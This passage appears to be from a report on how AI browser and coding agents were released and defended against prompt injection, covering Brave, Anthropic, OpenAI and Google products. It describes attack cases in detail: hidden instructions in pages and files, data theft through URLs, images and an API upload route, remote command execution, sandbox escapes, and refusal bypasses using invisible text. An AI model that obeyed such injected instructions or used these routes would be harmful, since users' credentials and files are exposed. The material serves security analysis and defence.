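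A second model, the "alignment checker", compares the agent's proposed action with the user's request. It receives the request and the agent's response, but not the raw web page, so an instruction hidden in the page can't reach it directly. If the two don't match, the browser warns the user and prompts for permission. Brave acknowledges that an attacker could still manipulate the checker indirectly, through the first model's output.

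Users can watch Brave's agent work in an open tab and pause it, and the agent can't delete its own session logs. The browser also shows any memory the agent proposes to save and lets the user undo it, so an injected instruction is less likely to survive into later sessions. To attract security researchers, Brave doubled its rewards for reports of flaws in the feature.

The separate profile and the blocked pages are containment, unlike the checker, and Brave says such guardrails are no proof of safety. The protection from the separate profile also depends on how people use it. According to Brave's help page, the profile and its data remain after the user closes the window. Someone who logs into an email account there so that the agent can answer messages gives it access to private data again. Without that login, the agent can still compare prices or research an article, but it can't do much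 with email.

On 5 May 2026, Brave announced that AI browsing had moved from Nightly to all its release channels, including the one most people use. It remained an early test behind a feature flag, a switch on a secondary settings page for experimental features. In July, TechRadar's *Brave Leo AI review* still described it as being in early testing. Brave also continued to release new abilities to Nightly first. In August, *Brave browser is testing WebMCP* (Cubbins, 2026) reported a Nightly test of a way for Leo to interact with websites directly instead of navigating their pages. Brave's May notice is its most recent statement on AI browsing, which was still unfinished.

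### Choosing by test score or by design

Anthropic expanded access as its attack rate fell, while Brave required certain protections before giving anyone access. Each approach catches problems that the other can miss.

A test score measures how often an attack works, which is what users care about. It can also show that a promising protection does very little. Against the November attacker, for instance, Anthropic's August safeguards reduced the attack success rate on Haiku 4.5 only from 12.0% to 11.1%. But a model that scores well may still fail against stronger attacks. On a harder test that Anthropic reported in 2026, Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025 failed 16.7% of the time, while Anthropic's newest models with current safeguards failed 0.3% of the time or less. In November, the extension resisted the attacks Anthropic tried as well as Anthropic had believed, but those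 attacks were easier than the ones professionals later wrote.

Outsiders can check a design requirement more easily. Brave's browser is open source, so anyone can see whether the agent's profile lacks the user's cookies. The protection also doesn't weaken when someone invents a more persuasive message. Anthropic recommends a separate profile without access to sensitive accounts but leaves users to set it up, and many of the people who most need one will never create it. Its announcements also promote the use of existing logins.

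Brave's list sets conditions for the first stage but none for leaving it. Brave wants to work towards "a solution that is safe for all users" but hasn't said how it would recognise one, and its May notice includes no test result to explain the move to all channels. Brave's strongest protection would be the hardest to keep in a finished product, because customers will want help with the accounts they use every day.

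A developer could use both methods. It could isolate the agent before anyone outside the company tries it, and announce in advance what attack rate in a test conducted by an outside party would justify giving the agent access to real accounts. It could also say what discoveries would lead it to reduce that access. Neither Anthropic nor Brave published conditions like these.

### What a preview label still does

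In August 2025 Anthropic limited exposure during the research preview by admitting only 1,000 people, asking for volunteers who didn't do sensitive work, and keeping Claude off financial sites. By July 2026 the extension was still officially a beta, but millions of people had it and the only condition was a paid subscription.

The beta label had some value as a warning. After Manifold published its findings, Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* noted that the extension was still in beta and advised readers to turn off the setting that let it act without asking. But a warning works only on people who notice it, and Anthropic used the label inconsistently. In late July, the heading of its store listing no longer included "(Beta)", but the text underneath still called the extension a beta. After general availability, Anthropic's safety guide still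 described the extension as "in beta in the Chrome browser".

The warnings also conflict with the product's purpose. In its announcement of general availability, Anthropic recommends the extension for internal dashboards, older company systems and suppliers' portals. In its safety guide, it strongly advises against using the extension with work accounts that hold sensitive company data, and many of those systems must hold such data. Anthropic also tells users in the guide that they remain responsible for everything Claude does in the browser on their behalf.

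Default settings limit exposure more reliably than labels. Brave's feature is present in every copy of its desktop browser, but it stays off until the user finds the flag, turns it on and restarts the browser. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* explains that the extension is also off by default on Enterprise plans, where an administrator has to turn it on and can restrict it to approved sites. Individual subscribers, who have no security department to make that decision for them, can install it and start using it immediately.

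## The case for releasing widely and patching quickly

Anthropic took almost four months to expand access to its agent from 1,000 testers to all its paying customers. OpenAI offered a similar agent to everyone on three of its subscription plans on the first day. OpenAI agrees with advocates of delay that nobody knows how to fix prompt injection completely. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares the attack to online scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". If so, a company that waits for a complete fix will never ship. OpenAI instead keeps attacking its own product, fixes what it finds and sends the fixes to every user.

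ChatGPT is well suited to quick patching because the model runs on OpenAI's computers, so users get a retrained version without installing anything. OpenAI can also look for the same attack across many users' sessions. Willison, who distrusts browser agents in general, liked this part of the plan because a new attack should work only briefly before OpenAI blocks it.

Suppose an attack reaches 1,000 users a day and works on 2% of them. It will have 60 victims if OpenAI blocks it after three days and 1,200 if OpenAI takes 60 days. But fast patching works much better against criminals who want many victims than against a spy who wants a particular one, because somebody has to notice the attack first. A mass mailing leaves a pattern across many accounts, while an email written for one company's finance director leaves almost none, and the spy may have taken the company's documents before anyone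 looks.

OpenAI also aims only to make attacks "increasingly difficult and costly", which is a lower standard than the one in the 99% argument. This goal makes most sense if attackers are after money and give up when an attack costs more than it earns. The 99% argument depends on an attacker who keeps trying until something works. Both kinds of attacker exist, and persistent attackers are more likely to go after people with valuable secrets.

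The comparison with scams is also imperfect. Scammers' targets differ from one another, but everyone's agent may run on the same model, so a message that fools one agent could fool many. But OpenAI can retrain that model for all its users at once, while nobody can retrain the public that way.

### The launch of ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI released Atlas on 21 October 2025, nine months after Operator, the agent it had reportedly held back over prompt injection. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), anyone with a Mac could use the browser, even on ChatGPT's free plan. Business customers got it as a beta, and large organisations and universities could use it if their administrators allowed it. The risky part was agent mode, in which ChatGPT clicks and types in the user's browser, and OpenAI offered it as a preview to Plus, Pro and Business subscribers. OpenAI set no limit like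 Anthropic's 1,000 testers, so anyone who paid for Plus could use the agent that day.

OpenAI prevented the agent from running code in the browser, downloading files, installing extensions or opening other programs on the computer. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the agent also asked permission before opening tabs and interacting with pages. The first group of limits keeps a hijacked agent away from the rest of the computer, but most people's email, bank accounts and work documents are on websites, where the agent was meant to work.

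In the announcement, OpenAI warned that malicious instructions hidden in a web page or email could make the agent steal data, and that its safeguards would not stop every attack. It said it had spent thousands of hours on red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and promised to patch whatever it discovered. It never used the term "prompt injection" and gave no attack success rate for Atlas. For details it referred readers to the system card, or safety report, for ChatGPT agent, which it had released in July. This was Willison's biggest complaint about the launch. He had been able to call Anthropic's 11.2% a catastrophic failure rate because Anthropic had published it.

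Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, posted a fuller account on Twitter the next day. He called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". He wrote that an attacker might only want to bias the agent's shopping advice, or might want it to fetch and leak private email or login details. OpenAI had used rewards to train the model to ignore malicious instructions, and had built systems to identify and block attack campaigns quickly. Its long-term goal was an agent that people could trust with their browser as they would trust their most competent and "security-aware colleague or friend".

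That was a candid statement for a security chief to make about a day-old product, but it came after people had started installing the browser, in a social media post that many of them will never have seen.

Stuckey compared the situation to computer viruses in the early 2000s, when people had to learn to use their computers responsibly. Willison doubts that the average user ever learned. He thinks efforts to stop viruses have worked much better on phones, which tightly restrict what software can do. If he's right, the history of viruses is a better argument for containment than for teaching users to be careful.

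### Logged-out mode and Watch Mode

Two of Atlas's safeguards depended on the user. One was logged-out mode, which keeps the agent out of the user's accounts. OpenAI recommended it for any task that didn't need account access.

For tasks that required logging in, Stuckey advised giving the agent narrow instructions on "very trusted sites". He thought that asking it to put ingredients in a shopping cart was generally safer than asking it to review the user's emails and do whatever was needed. This is sensible advice, but even a trusted site can contain text from strangers. For example, anyone can send a message to a user through an email provider the user trusts. OpenAI's own announcement suggested having the agent read a team's past documents at work, which would usually require logging in.

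The other was Watch Mode, an OpenAI feature that pauses the agent on sensitive sites when the user leaves the tab. It didn't turn on when Willison tested it on GitHub and a banking site, and the agent carried on even after he had switched to another application. OpenAI had said the pause applied to "specific sensitive sites", so his bank may not have been on the list, or the feature may have failed, and he couldn't tell which. His test showed that users couldn't safely assume Watch Mode was on, although one person's test the day after the launch can't establish how often it failed.

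Willison compared the idea to a driver-assisted car that requires hands on the wheel. The comparison also illustrates the safeguard's drawback, because someone who has to watch the agent fill in every form saves much less time than the advertising suggests.

### Comet before Atlas, Chrome after it

Atlas came out between two rival products. Perplexity, an AI search company, released its agentic browser, Comet, in July 2025 to subscribers paying $200 a month. It made Comet free for everyone on 2 October, less than three weeks before Atlas launched. Perplexity said Comet used classifiers to look for malicious instructions in pages and asked users to confirm sensitive actions, such as sending an email. These defences resembled OpenAI's.

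Google moved more slowly. In September 2025 it began giving American Chrome users a Gemini assistant that could answer questions about web pages but couldn't yet act on them. In December it published the security design for a version that could act, and in January 2026 it released that version, called auto browse, to paying American subscribers. The design limits the sites an agent may use and, much like Brave's, includes a second model that checks each proposed action. The agent also has to ask the user before it buys something or signs in with a saved password.

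Google came to market about three months after OpenAI and half a year after Perplexity. Outsiders could examine its design for several weeks before the release, whereas Willison had to wait until the day after Atlas launched for OpenAI's explanation. Google also had more reason to be careful, since a mistake in Chrome could affect far more people than one in a new browser.

### The December response loop

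On 22 December 2025 OpenAI announced a security update to Atlas's browser agent and explained how it had found the attacks that prompted the update. It had trained an LLM to act as an attacker, using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which successful attempts make similar behaviour more likely. An attempt succeeds if the text the attacker writes makes the agent do something harmful. Serious harm, such as a bank transfer, can take the agent dozens of steps, so the result of an attempt may not be clear for a long time. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because it can work with such delayed results.

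OpenAI's automated attacker can test a draft attack in a simulator before committing to it. The simulator predicts what the browser agent would do and returns a full trace of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can use the trace to find what went wrong, revise the draft and test it again, several times over. Outside attackers can experiment too, but they can't see the agent's reasoning because OpenAI doesn't disclose it to users. OpenAI hopes this advantage will let it find attacks before they do.

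When the attacker discovers a new class of successful attacks, OpenAI uses adversarial training to teach a new version of the agent to ignore them, concentrating on the attacks that currently work. The traces can also reveal weaknesses in the monitors and standing instructions around the model, which OpenAI can fix separately. OpenAI then releases the new version, and every Atlas user had the retrained agent by the time of the December announcement. OpenAI can also start this process from a real attack by imitating what it has seen criminals do.

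One of the attacks it found began with a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated its contents as instructions and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI designs its agents to ask for confirmation before sending an email, so a user who reads what they're approving could stop such a letter.

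OpenAI reported that the attacker had found strategies that neither its human testers nor outside researchers had. But the company published no attack success rate from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much safer Atlas became.

### Was two months quick or late?

The announcement came 62 days after Atlas's launch. In OpenAI's view, the plan had worked, because its own attacker had found the weakness, apparently before any criminal used it, and every user had received the fix automatically.

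The same dates suggest that OpenAI should have done the search before release. It owned the attacker, the simulator and the browser agent, and the method didn't require paying customers. Anthropic could argue that a pilot would reveal how people really use a browser agent, but OpenAI found the resignation attack without learning from customers' use. Until it shipped the fix, its subscribers were using an agent with that weakness in browsers where they were logged in to their accounts.

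OpenAI could reply that a search like this never ends. If it had started earlier, it might have found these attacks before the launch and some other class of attacks in December. That is a good reason not to wait until the attacker finds nothing, but a much weaker reason to launch before searching as much as OpenAI did in the two months after the launch. A developer could set a search budget in advance, spend it before the launch and publish the results.

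OpenAI has since moved in that direction. Its *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a stronger automated attacker that the company uses during model training to find weaknesses and fix them before wider deployment. GPT-Red trains against a group of defending models. It earns a reward for each successful attack, and the defenders earn one for resisting and finishing their original task, so each side has to improve as the other does. OpenAI says it has used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training every production model since GPT-5.3.

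One of GPT-Red's results casts doubt on the thousands of hours of testing that OpenAI cited when it launched Atlas. On scenarios that neither had trained on, GPT-Red found a successful attack on the older model GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, while human testers did so in 13%. If people miss that much, their failure to break a product is weak evidence that a machine couldn't.

The new training seems to work against at least some attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI trained with GPT-Red's help, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Indirect injections are the main concern for agents, and the evidence on those is less clear. OpenAI reports more than 97% accuracy on several tests involving browsing and developer tools, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports higher success rates for attacks that came through tools and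 outside content.

GPT-Red also successfully attacked a live product, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated copy, it got the real agent to mark an expensive item down to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI had reported the flaws by the time it published the results, but new safeguards for the machine, which was built by another company, Andon Labs, were still being tested. Instant updates are most plausible for OpenAI's own products, because other companies that build agents on a model have to fix their own software on their own timetable.

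Some outside experts doubted that a faster loop would be enough. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, said that automated attackers can catch obvious failures but "don't change the underlying dynamic" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). He wanted much clearer limits on what these systems may do and whose instructions they should follow. He thought that until then it was reasonable to doubt that the trade-off made sense for everyday users.

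### Patches that limit the agent

OpenAI seems to have partly accepted this criticism. In March 2026 it extended the comparison with scams by likening an AI agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer trains the worker to spot liars but expects some lies to succeed, so it also caps refunds. OpenAI concluded that developers should limit the damage a deceived agent can do, which is close to what advocates of containment had already argued.

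OpenAI gave the example of an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025. An email about a company restructuring told the user's AI assistant to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance" system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. OpenAI says its training makes the agent refuse most such attacks. For the rest, it relies on checking the web addresses an agent opens, which it also does in Atlas.

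OpenAI also added a way to switch off the riskiest features. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026) reported in February that OpenAI had announced a Lockdown Mode and labels marking some actions as an "Elevated Risk". In June, Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* that the mode disables live browsing, agent mode and deep research, a feature that reads many sources to write a report. A user who turns it on is in effect delaying the release for themselves, several months after OpenAI decided not to. That may be reasonable for people who know they're likely targets, but it does nothing for those who don't know.

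### From Atlas to Dots

In July 2026 OpenAI said it would close its Atlas browser on 9 August, less than ten months after launch, as it cut back on side projects (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*). It kept the browser's agent and moved the browsing features into ChatGPT's desktop app and, as MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026) noted, an extension for Chrome.

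OpenAI's next big agent, launched on 29 September 2026, went further. Called Dots, it offers assistants that keep working when the user isn't chatting with them. A dot might watch for a rise in the user's internet bill and look for a better deal. The day before, OpenAI had held back a new model because its own researchers had raised security concerns. According to *OpenAI CEO announces new AI agent and avoids mention of security concerns* (Huamani, 2026), Altman mentioned neither the model nor those concerns on stage.

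OpenAI did release Dots in stages. Personal accounts needed a Pro subscription, which started at $100 a month, until OpenAI tested Dots with some Plus subscribers in November. On 2 December it opened them to everyone on Plus, which costs $20. But the reasons it gave were mostly about computing power and usefulness. In *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), Altman said the first release was small because Dots used so much computing power and because OpenAI and its users needed to learn how people would use them. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported that more efficient models had made the wider release possible, and that work with Pro users had made Dots more reliable and capable. Neither article reported a security test that Dots had to pass before the wider release.

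The safeguards for dots differ from Atlas's, partly because of a year of experience. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a protected workspace for each dot, rules that the user can set, and a separate check before a dot acts. Each dot has its own browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers, and the user approves the use of each saved login. This is safer than letting an agent use a browser where the user is already signed in to their accounts, and it resembles Brave's separate profile. In the United States, dots can also make purchases with the user's approval.

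Dots gained the ability to sign in with saved passwords on the same day that Plus subscribers got access to them. If the user keeps those passwords in 1Password, the model never sees them, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). That prevents an attacker from tricking the dot into revealing a password. But the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears its cookies, so an attacker who hijacks a dot that is already signed in to an email account doesn't need the password. Watch Mode would be little help, since dots are meant to work without supervision. OpenAI warns that its protections against hidden instructions reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

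Businesses had less choice at the start. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced that Dots would be on by default for Enterprise customers, whereas Anthropic's Chrome extension was not on by default.

*OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI also plans to give Dots their own email addresses, so that people can copy their agent into a conversation. Unless OpenAI restricts who can write to those addresses, an attacker will be able to email the agent directly.

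## Coding tools that shipped with known flaws

OpenAI expected to discover new attacks on Atlas after launch and patch them as they appeared. In the winter of 2025–26, Google released a coding agent and Anthropic released an office assistant built from a coding agent. Before these releases, however, a researcher had already described specific ways to steal data from closely related products, and some of those methods still worked.

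Coding agents make the timing of a release especially hard to judge. An agent working on a software project reads bug reports, installation guides and other people's code, any of which may come from an attacker. The project folder often holds credentials, such as the keys to a company's cloud account, and the agent can send them out by opening a web address or running a command. A hijacked agent can also install software or delete files with all of the developer's permissions. Willison (2025) called these tools an "incredibly high value target" in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* and advised developers to let them see only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits.

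Developers use these agents to save time, but each request for approval slows them down. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes this problem in Claude Code. At launch, the agent could read files freely but needed permission to change a file, run a command or use the network. Within weeks, users were tiring of the requests, and they approved about 93% of them. Most requests are harmless and should be approved, so these users weren't necessarily careless. Anthropic then added a sandbox in which Claude could work without asking, which cut the number of requests by 84%.

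Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that attackers could exploit through a malicious project before the user had agreed to trust its folder. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup and ran a command that the attacker had put there. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer.

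### Antigravity's first week

Google released Antigravity, an integrated development environment (IDE), on 18 November 2025. An IDE is a program for writing and running code, and Antigravity's agents can use the editor, the command line and a browser. Google based it on code from the startup Windsurf, after paying about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported several flaws to Windsurf in May 2025 and published write-ups that August. A week after Antigravity's launch, in Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, he described five weaknesses in the new product and concluded that it shared many of Windsurf's. Two of the five came from Windsurf's code and let attackers steal data. In one, instructions hidden in a source file made the agent read a file of passwords and send the contents to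 an outside address, using a tool that didn't need the user's approval. In the other, the agent displayed an image whose web address contained the secrets.

Rehberger also got the agent to download and run a program. Under Antigravity's default setting, the agent decides whether a command is safe enough to run without asking the developer. The models often refused obviously malicious commands, but he got around the refusals of both Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. He could also hide the instructions in characters that Gemini can read but people can't see, so a developer who checked the file first wouldn't have seen them.

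The people who built Antigravity may not have known all this. Rehberger had sent his May reports to Windsurf, and Google's licence to use Windsurf's code may not have included its bug reports. But his write-ups had been public for three months, and he had told Google about the invisible text when its chatbot was still called Bard. He guessed that the launch had surprised Google's security team.

PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* demonstrates a similar attack. A developer asked the agent to follow an online guide to connecting accounting software, and the guide contained instructions in tiny type. The agent collected code and cloud credentials from the project. Antigravity's settings barred it from opening the credentials file, so it ran a command that printed the file. It then put the stolen data into a web address and opened that address in its browser. Google had limited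 the browser to a list of approved sites, but the default list included a public service that lets anyone record the requests sent to an address.

Google could take that service off the list without solving prompt injection. Rehberger, too, considered most of what he found relatively simple to fix. For example, Google could have required human approval before the agent used outside tools connected to it, a control that Antigravity lacked.

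### Google's list of known issues

Google published a page for bug hunters that listed two known issues in Antigravity. Attackers could use prompt injection to steal data or to run commands. Google said it was working on fixes, and it would not pay rewards for reports of either issue. Its reward programme for AI flaws already excluded prompt injection, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

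Google probably published the page listing these flaws between 18 and 21 November, after the launch and in response to reports. Rehberger writes that Google began documenting the issues after researchers started reporting them on launch day. The security company Mindgard reported a flaw on 19 November, and about 48 hours later Google closed the report with a link to the page. Google did not say on the page that it had considered these flaws before launch and decided to accept them.

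Companies have long shipped software with lists of known issues, usually small faults with workarounds. Publishing such a list is more honest than staying silent, and it saves researchers from spending days on flaws the company already knows about. Google's list went beyond small faults, in effect classing an attacker's ability to run commands on a developer's computer as a known issue. That entry applied whenever the agent could decide for itself which commands were safe, which was the default setting and the one Google recommended.

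Broad entries can also lead a company to dismiss new flaws as already known. Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) describes a malicious project that made the agent overwrite one of Antigravity's configuration files. The attacker's command then ran every time Antigravity started, even with no project open or after the user had uninstalled and reinstalled the program. Google replied that it already knew about the issue. Mindgard disagreed, because the flaw went far beyond data theft and worked even when the user had turned off automatic commands. Google's page asked researchers to report attacks that worked with that setting off.

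By 25 November, Google had widened the entry on data theft from one route to "multiple vectors" without telling Mindgard. Mindgard published its findings, and late that day Google contacted Mindgard through the reopened report and passed the flaw to the product team. Mindgard also argued that its attack wasn't prompt injection, since Antigravity is designed to obey the rules file that comes with a project. The argument is fair, but the classification makes little difference to a developer who has downloaded a stranger's project.

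The list may also have discouraged a useful report. PromptArmor didn't report its findings privately because Google had said it already knew about the risk of data theft. But PromptArmor's demonstration sent the data out through Antigravity's browser agent, which Google had excluded from the list.

Few users would look for warnings on a site for bug hunters, but Antigravity itself warned them when they first opened it that the agent could leak data. Mindgard complained that a similar warning, shown when a user opens a project, mentioned data theft and data loss but not that an attacker could take over the computer. Users who declined to trust the project because of this warning couldn't use the agent at all.

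Google did treat some prompt injection attacks as ordinary bugs. In *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity*, Lisichkin (2026) describes a flaw that he and colleagues at Pillar Security found in the agent's file search. Antigravity passed the agent's search text straight to another program, which could interpret certain text as an option to run files. An attacker could have the agent create a harmful file and then run a search that executed it.

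This worked even in Secure Mode, Antigravity's strictest setting, because Secure Mode checked commands but the search counted as a built-in tool. According to its own timeline, Pillar reported the flaw on 7 January 2026, and Google accepted it on 24 January, marked it fixed on 28 February and issued a reward in March. CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google's Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* dates the report to 6 January. By either date, the fix took a little over seven weeks.

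Google thus treated a fooled agent as a known issue and a failed security control as a bug. This distinction is sensible in principle and close to what advocates of containment want, but it protects only people who turn the controls on, and the controls kept failing. In March 2026 another researcher, ndevtk (2026), described a different way past Secure Mode in *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* and cited the same known-issues page to argue that it should count as a bug. The agent could edit a settings file so that the IDE would run a command the next time it opened the project. The agent in Visual Studio Code, the Microsoft editor on which Antigravity is built, asks the user before changing that file.

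### Cowork and the upload route

In October 2025, Anthropic's Claude chatbot could run code in a sandbox with access to a short list of websites. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* notes that this access was on by default on certain plans. The list included Anthropic's own API, which accepts file uploads. Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* that hidden instructions could make Claude use an attacker's API key to upload a user's data to the attacker's Anthropic account, up to 30 megabytes at a time.

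Rehberger reported this on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as a model safety issue outside the scope of its programme. On 30 October it confirmed that such flaws were in scope and blamed the closure on a "process hiccup". Rehberger had suggested fixing the flaw by letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

Eleven weeks after the report, on 12 January 2026, Anthropic released Claude Cowork, a tool for office work built on the foundations of Claude Code. The user gives it a folder, and Claude reads, edits and creates files there. It was released as a research preview for Mac users on the Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month. Anthropic said it had built Cowork in a week and a half, with Claude Code writing all of it. This led The Decoder to question, in *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*,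 whether security had received enough attention.

Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed Rehberger's route working in the new product. In the demonstration, a user connects a folder of confidential property documents and uploads a Word file found online that contains instructions in nearly invisible white type. When the user asks for an analysis of the documents, Claude sends the attacker the largest one it can find, in this case a loan estimate that includes partial Social Security numbers. The user never has to approve anything. PromptArmor used Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but a similar attack worked on Opus 4.5, which was better at resisting injections.

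Anthropic had warned users that Cowork had "unique risks due to its agentic nature and internet access". The February version of *Using Cowork safely* advised them to keep financial documents and other sensitive files away from Claude and to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". Willison thought it unfair to ask this of people who don't program. The advice also fitted poorly with Anthropic's suggestion that people use Cowork to organise their desktops, where many keep such files. In PromptArmor's demonstration, users had to expand a panel and read a command to see the full upload request.

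Anthropic's first response again stressed that users should monitor Claude, according to Apostol (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. The company also confirmed that it planned to update Cowork's virtual machine to change how it interacted with the vulnerable interface. On 16 January, the day that article came out, Anthropic opened Cowork to subscribers on its $20 Pro plan, as Willison noted, although the fix was still only planned.

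Anthropic later explained that its software had checked where the data was going and allowed the transfer because the address was Anthropic's own. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," the company wrote. In the repaired version, a checkpoint inside the virtual machine passes only requests that carry that machine's own session token, so it rejects an attacker's key. Rehberger had recommended a very similar fix in October.

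Anthropic's explanation gives no date for the repair. *Claude Cowork Steals Your Files*, a blog post by rentierdigital and a relatively weak source, dates it to mid-February and calls it partial. If that date is right, the repair came about 16 weeks after Rehberger's report and five weeks after Cowork's launch.

### Codex without the internet

OpenAI took a different approach with Codex, its coding agent. Until 3 June 2025, the version that runs on OpenAI's computers had no internet access while it worked. Altman announced internet access that day, saying it was "off by default" and involved "complex tradeoffs" (Willison, 2025, *Codex agent internet access*). OpenAI was also starting to offer Codex to subscribers on its $20 plan, so the agent reached many more people just as the risky option was introduced.

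An offline agent can still use the software packages a project needs, because OpenAI splits each task into two stages. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the setup stage downloads those packages, with access to the network and to any secrets the developer has configured. OpenAI then removes the secrets and disconnects the network before the agent starts. An attacker who hijacks the agent can still damage the code, perhaps by adding a flaw that the developer fails to notice, but has no direct way to send the project elsewhere. The version of Codex that runs on a developer's own computer also has no network access by default.

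Developers sometimes need more internet access than this, for example when the agent has to look up documentation. They can turn it on for a particular project environment. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes how to limit it to chosen sites or to requests that only retrieve information, though such requests can still leak data through the web address. OpenAI also offers a preset list of sites that programmers commonly need. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* warns that the list includes several routes that researchers have shown can be used to steal data.

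Once a developer gives Codex internet access, it is vulnerable in much the same way as its rivals. Rehberger showed in Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* that a bug report could hijack a connected agent and make it run an attacker's code. OpenAI puts a warning label on the setting. According to its *Elevated risk labels*, the company reserves this label for features whose risks the industry can't yet fully address.

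| Product and release | Known at launch | What users were told | Time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Antigravity, 18 November 2025 | Public write-ups of the same flaws in Windsurf, which had received them in May | The agent could leak data. A list of known issues followed within about three days | Listed issues still open a week after launch. Pillar's separate flaw took just over seven weeks |
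| Claude Cowork, 12 January 2026 | The upload route, reported on 25 October | It was a preview with unique risks. Keep sensitive files away and watch for suspicious actions | About 16 weeks from the first report, if the mid-February date is right |
| Internet access in Codex, 3 June 2025 | The general risk of prompt injection and data theft | Read about the risks before turning it on | No complete fix. The feature stays off unless the user enables it |

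Four months after the Codex decision, OpenAI released Atlas with an agent that could work in users' logged-in accounts. The decisions probably differed partly because a risky function is easier to hold back when the product still works without it. Codex can do most of a programmer's task offline, but a browser agent is useless without the internet.

### Users who can judge the risk

The best defence of these releases is that their users could protect themselves. Anthropic argues that approval requests are workable in Claude Code because its typical user can read a command and already installs strangers' code several times a week. Cowork began as a labelled preview, and its users chose which folders Claude could access. In the launch announcement, quoted in Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork*, Anthropic promised to "improve it rapidly from here".

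Expertise protects users less than this defence implies. In a controlled exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed a colleague a prompt that looked like a routine work request, and the colleague pasted it into Claude Code. The setup steps included an instruction to read the user's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 attempts. The exercise shows that someone who works at an AI company can approve an attack without recognising it, though it wasn't indirect prompt injection, because the user supplied the text. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have stopped the theft.

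Office workers are even less able to protect themselves. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Apostol that people with strong technical skills know how to isolate an agent or avoid a risky connection, while Cowork's intended users generally don't. In its May account, Anthropic likewise wrote that a non-technical worker shouldn't have to judge commands, and that the limits on such a product should be "absolute and always-on". Willison had raised a similar objection in January.

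Anthropic gave Cowork, its tool for non-programmers, stronger isolation than Claude Code had. Cowork ran in a full virtual machine that could access only the folder the user had chosen, and the user's credentials stayed outside it. But office workers who couldn't judge commands depended completely on this isolation, which had a gap that Anthropic had known about for eleven weeks.

The usual argument against waiting, that a complete fix may never come, is also weak here because the upload route was a much smaller problem and Rehberger had already proposed a repair. Anthropic couldn't have turned the network off, as Codex did, because Cowork's first version needed to reach Anthropic's own interface to function. But it could have waited for the new checkpoint. Going by the mid-February date, that would have delayed Cowork by about five weeks, or perhaps less if the engineers had started on it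 in October.

Cowork was still vulnerable after that one route was repaired. In July 2026, TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* reported that researchers had used a separate flaw in Linux to escape the virtual machine and reach other files on a Mac. By then, Anthropic had moved Cowork to its own cloud computers by default, but people who still ran it locally had to tighten the settings themselves. A later version of the guidance, Anthropic's *Use Cowork safely*, still asks users to watch for suspicious actions and to be especially careful with a feature that lets Claude click and type directly on their screen, without the permission checks that apply to Cowork's other tools.

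## Whether there is a fix worth waiting for

Five more weeks would have let Anthropic close the upload route before it released Cowork, but probably wouldn't have made Claude much better at spotting a malicious instruction. A developer that wants to use a delay for more than closing one route can improve the model, through training and filters, or build limits that still work when the model fails. Progress on the model is easier to track than progress on the limits because some companies publish attack success rates, but those rates are easy to misread.

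### The 31.5% and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.8

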